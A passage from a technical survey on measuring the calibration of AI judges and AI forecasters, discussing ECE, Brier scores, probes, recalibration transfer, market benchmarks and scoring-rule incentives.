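| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.643 | 0.180 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.497 | 0.393 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.203 | 0.742 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were the only two of the 14 judges to beat the constant forecast. Their ECEs are practically equal, since a calibrated judge can get an ECE of up to about 0.05 by chance on 350 items with ten bins. The Brier score shows that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was more informative.

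For most of the other judges, the overconfidence is much too large to come from noise or binning. Measuring confidence differently did not remove it. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.393 for stated confidence, 0.471 for agreement among ten replies and 0.451 for token probability. Mistral-Nemo's ECE was slightly lower with the last two methods than with stated confidence, but it never fell below 0.64.

Six of the 14 models scored below 50% accuracy, although a judge that picked at random between two responses would be right half the time. The scoring probably counts something besides wrong picks as an error, such as verdicts that change when the responses swap places. If so, part of the measured overconfidence arises because the evaluator scored a different event from the one the judge rated its confidence in.

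*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* also proposes a new measure, the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with a confidence within ten points of 0 or 100:

TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × share of verdicts in that range

The measure is meant to reward judges whose confident verdicts people can use, but its formula does not compare confidence with accuracy. A judge that is right 60% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.105, while an equally accurate judge that states 60% scores 0. The measure therefore rewards overconfidence in any judge that is right more than half the time.

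### Probes on internal activations

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on the last-token activations of eight judges to predict whether each verdict was right, minimizing the Brier score. The data were about 23,000 pairs of responses, some labeled by human preference and the others by correctness. The main comparison uses the Kuiper statistic (the range of the running total of a judge's errors) and ECE with ten bins. The results for Llama 70B follow, with Kuiper first and ECE second.

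| Test set | Stated confidence | Majority of ten replies | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, same source as training | 0.135 / 0.131 | 0.215 / 0.202 | 0.017 / 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.152 / 0.145 | 0.238 / 0.224 | 0.062 / 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.035 / 0.045 | 0.040 / 0.041 | 0.065 / 0.067 |

The probe did best on data like its training data, and it kept most of its advantage on JudgeBench. It also used about a tenth of the compute needed to generate ten replies. On the easier RewardBench, it did worse than both alternatives. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are usually right on that benchmark, so their usual high confidence matches their accuracy, while the probe's confidence is too low. For a smaller judge, a Llama 8B model trained for judging, the Kuiper statistic on RewardBench was 0.009 for stated confidence and 0.166 for the probe.

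Neither measure in these tables reflects resolution, so a probe could score well by staying close to the base rate. Radharapu and colleagues do report that accuracy was higher among the probes' most confident verdicts, though fewer verdicts reached that level. Xi and colleagues split the Brier score in their comparison, which gives stronger evidence that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

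The choice of measure also sometimes changed which method did best. For the judge GPT-OSS 20B on correctness, the probe had the better Kuiper statistic (0.069, against 0.093 for agreement among replies) but the worse ECE (0.119 against 0.098). The Kuiper statistic here multiplies each residual by the stated probability, so errors at high confidence count more. This weighting suits users who keep only confident verdicts, but it means the usual thresholds for the Kuiper test do not apply.

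### Moving a judge to a new task

An AI judge can keep ranking answers well on a new task while its probabilities become badly wrong. Suppose it assigns a 0.9 probability of being correct to each answer in one group and 0.6 to each answer in another, and 90% of the first group and 60% of the second are correct. On a harder task, it assigns the same probabilities to groups in which 50% and 20% of the answers are correct. It still ranks the better group higher, but both probabilities are 0.4 too high.

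Afrin and Shihab studied whether a recalibration map fitted on one task works on another. With eight tasks, each judge provides 56 ordered pairs of an old and a new task. They tested eight small judges on answers from two different models, four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes 1,176 transfers in all. They fitted the maps either on 24 labels from the old task or on 16 from the new one, and tested them on 24 other items from the new task. For the 448 main transfers, the average results were:

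| Map | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | old task | −0.147 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | new task | −0.171 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | old task | −0.052 | 0.34 |
| Platt scaling | new task | −0.136 | 0.12 |

The two figures that Afrin and Shihab emphasize, 0.09 and 0.34, come from different maps. With temperature scaling, labels from the new task reduced the share made worse only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the error bars overlap widely. Those labels mattered much more with Platt scaling. Platt scaling multiplies the logit of each probability by one number and adds another. The added number raises or lowers all the probabilities together, so it probably carries over the old task's base rate, which may be wrong for the new one.

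The better a judge's raw probabilities are, the more a calibration map fitted on another task can worsen them. For the four newer judges, Platt scaling fitted on the old task worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this transferred scaling raised (worsened) the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task lowered it by 0.052 and never made it worse. Afrin and Shihab treat the Sonnet result as descriptive because it comes from a single judge.

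A change in accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether the old map still works. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.25 to half of the answers and 0.75 to the rest. On one new task, 25% of the low-scored answers and 75% of the high-scored answers are correct. On another, those percentages are reversed. Half of all answers are correct on both tasks, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

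Afrin and Shihab also built a test that can prove a map has failed. It relies on the fact that the calibration error is at least the difference between the base rate and the mean stated probability. With 1,024 labels per task, the test caught only 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 0.10. An auditor with a small budget should therefore use the labels to recalibrate rather than to prove that the old map is bad.

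Each transfer is tested on 24 items, so its results are very noisy. Even with only four bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an expected ECE of about 0.13. Afrin and Shihab therefore interpret ECE only when it is averaged over many transfers, and they base their conclusions on the Brier score and log loss.

### Models that rate their own answers

A model that states its confidence in its answers is grading its own work. ffrench-Constant and colleagues split ConfidenceBench's 200 questions equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

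The paper describes the Brier score as a measure of calibration and calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best-calibrated model because it had the lowest score. But its score of 0.103 was the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's to three decimals. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly better calibrated by SmoothECE, with a value of 0.059 compared with Gemini's 0.115. Gemini matched its Brier score by being right more often.

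Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875, but their confidence may still be useful. A random guesser is wrong three quarters of the time, so its results are easier to predict than those of a model that is right 60% of the time. Two of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat a constant forecast of their own accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse. Flash-Lite did far worse, scoring 0.367 against 0.247 for the constant forecast.

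Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to predict its success on problems before it tried them. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. It then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers removed 13 entries, mostly because the problem was already solved or badly stated. Of the other 87, the model settled nine, with proofs checked by computer.

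| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The mean stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. The model was overconfident in every band, so no errors cancel and the ECE of 0.513 does not depend on these bands. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 0.5.

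The AUROC was 0.714, so the model's probabilities gave some indication of which problems it would settle. Khaitan and colleagues point out that it settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher, but only 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, though, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10 even if the problems are independent, and they were not, since the model settled two linked problems with one argument and three with another. The ranking also does little to improve the Brier score. Dividing every probability by six, a correction known only in hindsight, would have lowered the score to about 0.090, compared with 0.093 for a constant forecast of the success rate.

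The selection of problems limits the conclusion. A calibrated model would have passed this test, because it could have solved 60% of the problems it rated at 0.6. But a model with random errors in its estimates will look worse on the problems it rates highest, because those tend to be the ones it overrates. The study also provides no evidence about probabilities below 0.5.

### How benchmarks report calibration

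*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a prominent benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, reports root-mean-square calibration error alongside accuracy. The error was above 70% for every model tested. Later papers that follow the benchmark differ in how they describe its bins. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 equal-width bins. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, uses released code that sets a parameter called β to 40. In similar code printed in *AssertBench* (2025), β is the number of answers per bin after sorting by confidence. If β means the same thing in both, the bins are equal-mass, and the two binning methods would give different calibration errors for the same answers.

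When each bin holds a fixed number of answers, a larger test adds more bins but doesn't reduce the noise in each bin's squared gap. With 40 answers per bin, a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread confidence would score about 0.065 whether the test had 400 questions or 40,000. Answers with the same stated confidence cause another problem. If a model states 100% for 1,700 of 2,500 answers, the code has to divide them among more than 40 bins, and the division may depend on their order in the file.

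None of this matters much for calibration errors of 70%, which come from models that are nearly always wrong and nearly always confident. But part of that overconfidence comes from how the organizers chose the questions. They rejected any that leading models answered correctly, which would make even a calibrated model look overconfident, as on Dorst's hard tests. The effect is weaker for newer models that weren't used to select the questions, though they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

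A low error on this measure would not be enough either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The error would be the worst possible if the model stated 0% confidence but was always right.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both ECE and the Brier score for ten models on this benchmark. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode had almost the same ECE, 0.479 and 0.474, but GPT-5-nano had the better Brier score, 0.332 against 0.424. If both models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence and ECE imply that GPT-5-nano was right about 3% of the time and DeepSeek about 29%. Forecasting those rates for every question would have given Brier scores of about 0.03 and 0.20. GPT-5-nano was therefore much further above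 its baseline, and its lower Brier score mainly reflects how predictable its failures were.

Wang and colleagues also told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost up to 100 points and declining to answer scored 0. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The models still answered almost every question. Results improved for all ten models when the researchers applied the rule to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. But at penalties of 10 or more, all ten still lost points on average, so never answering would have scored better than relying on the stated confidence.

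Other benchmarks report calibration differently. ConfidenceBench reports the Brier score first and ECE with ten equal-width bins second. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, uses four bins with edges at 60, 80 and 90, which gives more detail where models put most of their answers. In the audit's simpler condition, GPT-5.6 Sol had 123 answers in the top bin. Their average confidence was 98.5%, but 83% were right. Unlike ConfidenceBench, the audit leaves out answers without a numerical confidence. Publishing every answer with its stated confidence would let readers compute whichever measure they prefer.

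### Correcting a pass rate

Many evaluations don't use a judge's probabilities and report only the pass rate, the share of answers that the judge marks as correct. Calibration measures do not measure how far this rate is from the true share of correct answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adjust the pass rate with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening.

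Let s be the chance that the judge passes a correct answer (its sensitivity), and t the chance that it rejects a wrong one (its specificity). If a share θ of the answers is correct, the expected pass rate is

P = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − t)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (P + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers (s = 0.9), fails 70% of incorrect ones (t = 0.7), and passes 60% of all the answers it grades. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5. With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more than 75% are. A comparison of two models can therefore be wrong even if the same judge grades both.

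The auditor has to estimate s and t from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers graded by people and an unlimited number graded by the judge, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 0.41 to 0.59. If the auditor ignored the judge and had people grade 200 randomly chosen answers, the interval would run from 0.43 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues calculate that when s and t are equal, the judge is worth using only if both are above about 0.85 and the share of correct answers is not too close to 0 or 1.

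On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But none of the seven judges tested there was accurate enough to improve on human grading alone with the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The method also assumes that graders agree, or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements.

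The correction still works if the new answers are better or worse than the ones people graded, as long as s and t stay the same. Recalibrated probabilities can become wrong even then, because they depend on the share of answers that are correct. With s at 0.9 and t at 0.7, an answer that the judge passes has a 75% chance of being correct when half of all answers are correct, but only a 43% chance when a fifth are. s and t may also change with the task, since harder questions can make a judge miss more errors. An auditor who moves a judge to a new kind of question should grade some of the new answers by hand before applying either correction.

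## Auditing AI forecasters

An auditor can check an AI judge's verdicts as soon as someone has labeled the answers, but can't check a forecast until its question resolves, which can take months. Auditors therefore often have few resolved questions to work with. The outcomes may also share a cause, base rates vary widely between questions, and some questions are resolved incorrectly.

### Working around the wait

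Researchers often backtest models instead of waiting for events to resolve. They ask a model about past events and give it only information from before a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues show how this can leak answers. Suppose a 2025 backtest asks a model to predict, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. The model can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026, and the question could have resolved before then only if she had died. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

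Date-limited searches can also return pages updated after the limit, and a model's training data sometimes covers events after its stated cutoff. A safer backtest starts a few months after that cutoff and uses only questions that would be resolved by the evaluation date whatever the outcome. Both rules reduce the number of usable questions.

Another workaround is to compare forecasts on open questions with current market prices. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) measured the squared distance between the model's probability and the price for open questions on the prediction market Polymarket. ForecastBench is a benchmark that keeps adding new questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets. According to Paleka and colleagues, it also used crowd forecasts as its standard for unresolved questions. Such a measure gives a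 perfect score to a model that copies the price and a worse score to one that is more accurate than the market.

### Prophet Arena and the market

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a prediction market on questions that were still open. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses events from Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a claim turns out true. The price serves as the market's probability. The comparison covers 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025, 76% of them in sports. The last column shows the average payout from betting $1 on each claim, taking the side that the forecaster's probability favored at the current price.

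| Forecaster | Brier score | Difference from market | ECE | Payout per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | −0.003 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | +0.002 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | +0.007 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | +0.010 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | +0.032 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market | 0.187 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

All five models have a lower ECE than the market, but only GPT-5 has a lower Brier score, and its lead is smaller than the 0.006 margin of error. The full comparison has 23 entries, some of them the same model with different settings. Eighteen beat the market on ECE, but only two, both versions of GPT-5, rank above it on Brier score.

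The lower ECEs do not show that the models' forecasts contained information missing from the market prices. Every model's input included the current prices and a set of news reports. A model could get a lower ECE than the market by correcting a general tendency of prices to be too high or too low, without adding any information about the event. The 18 results are also not independent, since all the models forecast the same events from the same material.

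Better calibration also improved the Brier score only slightly here. An error of 0.069 on every claim adds 0.069² = 0.0048 to the score, while an error of 0.042 adds 0.0018. The difference of 0.003 is enough that calibration alone could account for GPT-5's whole lead. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ECE of the five but a worse Brier score than the market, which suggests that its forecasts had less resolution than the market's.

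This calculation is rough because the two measures weight the data differently. The Brier score counts every event equally, while the ECE pools all 72,136 yes-or-no claims, about 53 per event, so events with many possible answers dominate it. The ECEs of GPT-5 and the market differ by 0.027, but they have no error bars. With ten bins, chance alone would give a calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.004 if all the claims were independent, but about 0.03 if each event provided only as much information as one claim.

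The result may still be informative about prices. As the benchmark converts them, they differed from observed frequencies by about seven percentage points on average, and someone who took them at face value might have done better with a model's forecasts. An auditor could recalibrate the prices on earlier events and compare again to see whether the models add anything else. Betting is another test. No model broke even, and the highest payout among all 23 entries was $0.982. The test is demanding, though, because it requires a bet on every claim, even when the forecaster barely disagrees with the price.

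Forecasts made well before an event are better evidence of skill. On these forecasts, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market, although the models had seen its prices. The market overtook them as the event approached, because traders reacted faster to news. Yang and colleagues therefore leave forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results.

### Combined forecasts

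Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used ForecastBench data to test whether two weaker models together can match a stronger one. They formed 16 groups of models that had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions, and used the model with the best Brier score in each group as the benchmark. They combined the forecasts of two weaker models in a weighted sum, with fitted weights. The table shows how often the 1,121 pairs succeeded.

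| The pair does at least as well as | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| the best model in its group | 28% | 69% |
| both of its own members | 96% | 63% |

The pairs look better on ECE when compared with the best model, and better on the Brier score when compared with their own members. How the researchers chose the best model helps explain the first row. They picked it by its Brier score on the test questions, so it was probably both good and somewhat lucky on that measure. They didn't select it for a low ECE, so it was easier to beat on ECE.

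The fitted weights also recalibrate the forecasts, because they need not add up to 1. In one group, the best pair took 0.53 times the forecast of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus 0.13 times that of GPT-4o. If both models said 60%, the combined forecast would be about 40%. Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the gains. The best recalibrated single model matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups. This suggests that combining forecasts adds something, but the test favors pairs because there are more of them to choose from. A group with 15 weaker models has 105 possible pairs.

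### Football forecasts

Schedules and official results make sports forecasts easy to score, but a tournament has few matches. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models for the 104 matches of the 2026 men's World Cup. Its Brier score sums the squared errors over a home win, a draw and an away win, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.667. These scores are not comparable with Prophet Arena's.

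The models' average scores a day before kickoff ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. None of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging all seven models improved the score by only 0.005 over the typical model. Web search made a clearer difference, lowering the score from 0.535 to 0.512. Forecasting with web search two hours before kickoff, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.497, practically the same as the bookmakers' 0.498.

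Schröder and colleagues checked calibration with curves, which broadly followed the diagonal. Using curves was sensible because an ECE ranking of the seven models on only 104 matches would have been mostly noise. Asking each model for more forecasts of the same matches would not have reduced that noise much.

### Questions with different base rates

Proper scores also have problems when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the first 50 questions. Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but has modest skill on the first 50, which lowers its Brier score on them from 0.25 to 0.15.

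| Forecaster | Coin flips | Rare events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| States base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Modest skill on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

Perfect foresight on the rare events improves the Brier score less than modest skill on the coin flips, because stating 5% on the rare events already scores 0.0475 and leaves little to gain. Log loss narrows the gap almost to a tie. If the forecaster with modest skill gets its 0.15 from calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%, its log loss is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events.

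Real benchmarks contain such mixtures. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, about half of which came from a database of armed conflicts. Some of these questions ask whether a country will have more incidents of a given kind than usual in the next 30 days, and others ask whether it will have more than ten times the usual number.

An auditor can measure skill relative to the base rate in each group of questions. The forecaster with perfect foresight on rare events removes 100% of the baseline score on those questions and 0% on coin flips, an average of 50%. The other forecaster removes 0% on rare events and 40% on coin flips, an average of 20%, so the ranking reverses. The auditor should fix the groups and their base rates beforehand and publish the results for each group. But results on rare events are very noisy. There is an 8% chance that none of the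 50 rare events happens, and then a forecaster who always says 0% looks perfect.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Forecasters who choose their questions, or who join a benchmark at different times, may face questions of different difficulty. In Peng and colleagues' data, the best models in groups that shared questions had Brier scores between 0.075 and 0.111 on political questions and between 0.210 and 0.247 on financial ones. A mediocre political forecaster would therefore appear to beat the best financial forecaster.

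The simplest solution is to compare forecasters only on questions that all of them answered, as Peng and colleagues did. But this discards data, and it fails when two forecasters share few questions. An auditor can instead estimate each question's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.15 on a set of political questions and 0.24 on a set of financial ones. A forecaster who scores 0.13 on the political questions is 0.02 better than average, while one who scores 0.21 on the financial questions is 0.03 better and ranks higher. If stronger forecasters tend to answer certain questions, those questions will look easier than they are, so the auditor should estimate skill and difficulty together. This requires enough shared questions to link all the forecasters, directly or through others.

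When a crowd forecast or market price exists, the auditor can subtract its score from the model's on each question, so a model that copies the crowd gets exactly zero. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring this difference, the model's edge, and letting the model see past market data, as human forecasters can. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5's edge was 0.009 on 816 events, mostly sports, but 0.021 on a set of 152 events divided equally among sports, entertainment, politics and other topics. The larger edge is uncertain because the second set is so small.

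Subtracting the crowd's score does not change the incentive to be honest, because the forecaster cannot influence that score. But it does not solve the problem with rare events, where even a perfect forecaster can beat a crowd that states the base rate by only 0.0475.

### Wrong resolutions

Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions wrongly or controversially. Paleka and colleagues cite an automated web-search method that got 1% to 5% of resolutions wrong. Such errors can make honest forecasts score worse than cautious ones.

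Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share η of resolutions are wrong at random. An honest forecaster has an expected log loss of 1/2 + η. Another forecaster clamps its probabilities, raising any below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. The best limit is

t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

and the expected log loss is then 1/2 − η + ln(1 + 2η), which is always lower than the honest forecaster's. If 5% of resolutions are wrong, the best limit is 0.09 and clamping lowers the log loss from 0.550 to 0.545.

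The average gain is small because few probabilities in this example are extreme. It is larger for a forecaster who is often nearly certain. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and 1% of resolutions are wrong, the chance that the question resolves "yes" is about 0.011. Stating 0.001 gives an expected log loss of 0.077, while stating 0.011 gives 0.060. Log loss is still proper here, but it rewards forecasters for stating the probability of the recorded answer rather than of the event.

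The same is true of the Brier score, but honesty worsens the score by at most η² per question, or 0.0001 if 1% of resolutions are wrong. An auditor who doubts the resolutions should therefore rely more on the Brier score, or apply the same limits to everyone's probabilities before computing log loss. Rechecking resolutions without looking at the forecasts also helps. Rechecking only the surprising ones would favor confident forecasters, because it would correct the errors that hurt them but not the ones that helped them.

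### Betting on a shared cause

Honest forecasts get the best average result under a proper score, but a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues give an example with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, each of many later flips has a 2/3 chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a 1/3 chance. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result should state 1/2 for every flip. The table shows the expected log loss per flip.

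| Forecast for every flip | Hidden coin heads | Hidden coin tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never finishes first if there are many flips, because one of the gamblers is always right. ECE has the same problem. In the long run, the lucky gambler has an ECE of 0 and the honest forecaster 0.17. Adding flips doesn't help, since they all depend on the same hidden coin.

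An election can serve as the hidden coin. In September 2024, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidency, and a forecaster could gamble by treating one result as certain. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. It is unclear whether language models do this, but choosing among models can have the same effect. A developer who tests 50 models on one year's questions and keeps the one with the best score may keep one that happened to lean toward the right election result.

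The remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. In the coin example, a gambler has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster in one period. Over four equally long periods with independent hidden coins, the gambler has to guess all four correctly, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening. Each period needs its own questions and forecasting date, so that a given election is still undecided in only one period. Some gambler may still guess right every time, and this becomes more likely as more models are tested.

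### Proper scores as training rewards

Training a forecaster with different proper scores can have different effects. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using five proper scores as rewards. For each question, the model produced eight forecasts, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

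The scores differ in how strongly they favor one forecast over another. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 0.05 to 0.15 improves the log score six times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, but the Brier score only twice as much. The other three rewards were the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast, and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 0.5.

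The table gives results on 965 new questions. The last three columns give estimates of how much changes in bias, information and noise each reduced the Brier score, as percentages of the untrained model's score. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. A negative value means the model got worse in that respect.

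| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | | | |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

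The log and Brier rewards led to the same Brier score, but the Brier-trained model gained more information, while the log-trained model became less erratic. Turtel and colleagues suggest that someone who can average several forecasts may prefer the Brier-trained model, because averaging reduces noise, while someone who acts on single forecasts may prefer the log-trained model.

Reducing bias produced the largest or joint-largest gain for every reward. Simple recalibration could probably have achieved much of that gain without retraining the model. AUROC, which recalibration with an increasing function cannot improve, rose only from 0.725 to between 0.735 and 0.751.

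Small differences in the table are unreliable, because the main experiment trained only one model per reward. Turtel and colleagues later trained three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward. The log-trained models now had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.165 against 0.166, and the average AUROCs were identical. The difference in information and noise remained. The ECEs of the three log-trained models ranged from 0.031 to 0.063, although only the random seed differed. With 965 questions and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.03, so some of this variation is probably sampling noise. The study started from one model and used one set of training settings, so other models might respond differently to the rewards.

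### Probabilities that change during a task

An AI agent that works through a long task can update its probability of success after every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose scoring all these probabilities with the Trajectory Proper Score, a weighted sum of a proper score over the steps:

Score = Σₜ wₜ · S(pₜ, y)

Here pₜ is the probability stated at step t, y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the weights wₜ add up to 1. The default weights are larger for earlier steps. For three steps, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If an agent states 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and then succeeds, its weighted Brier score is 0.25/2 + 0.16/3 + 0.01/6 = 0.18.

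Trajectory ECE, an existing measure, reduces each run to one number, such as the last or lowest probability, and then sorts the runs into bins. An agent that always states its average success rate gets a trajectory ECE of zero. The weighted sum, by contrast, is strictly proper, so only an agent that states its real chance of success at every step gets the best expected score.

The proof requires weights fixed in advance. But Raghu and colleagues calculate them from the length of each run, which may depend on whether the agent succeeds. Suppose half of all runs succeed after two steps and half fail after five. The first step then has a weight of 2/3 in successful runs and 1/3 in failed ones. A forecaster gets the best expected score at that step by reporting a probability of 2/3, although the real chance of success is 1/2.

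Forecasting questions can have the same problem. "Will the bill pass by December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If an evaluator averages the daily scores for each question and then averages across questions, each day counts more on questions that resolve early. This rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of a yes. Giving each day or step a weight that does not depend on when the question or run ends removes this incentive.

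Some runs end without an outcome because the agent reaches a limit on steps or computing time. Leaving them out can change which agent looks better. Raghu and colleagues would ideally score such a run by its chance of success if it had continued, which an evaluator can estimate by resuming it many times from where it stopped. When that takes too much computation, they count the run as a failure, which rewards agents for predicting success within the limit rather than eventual success.
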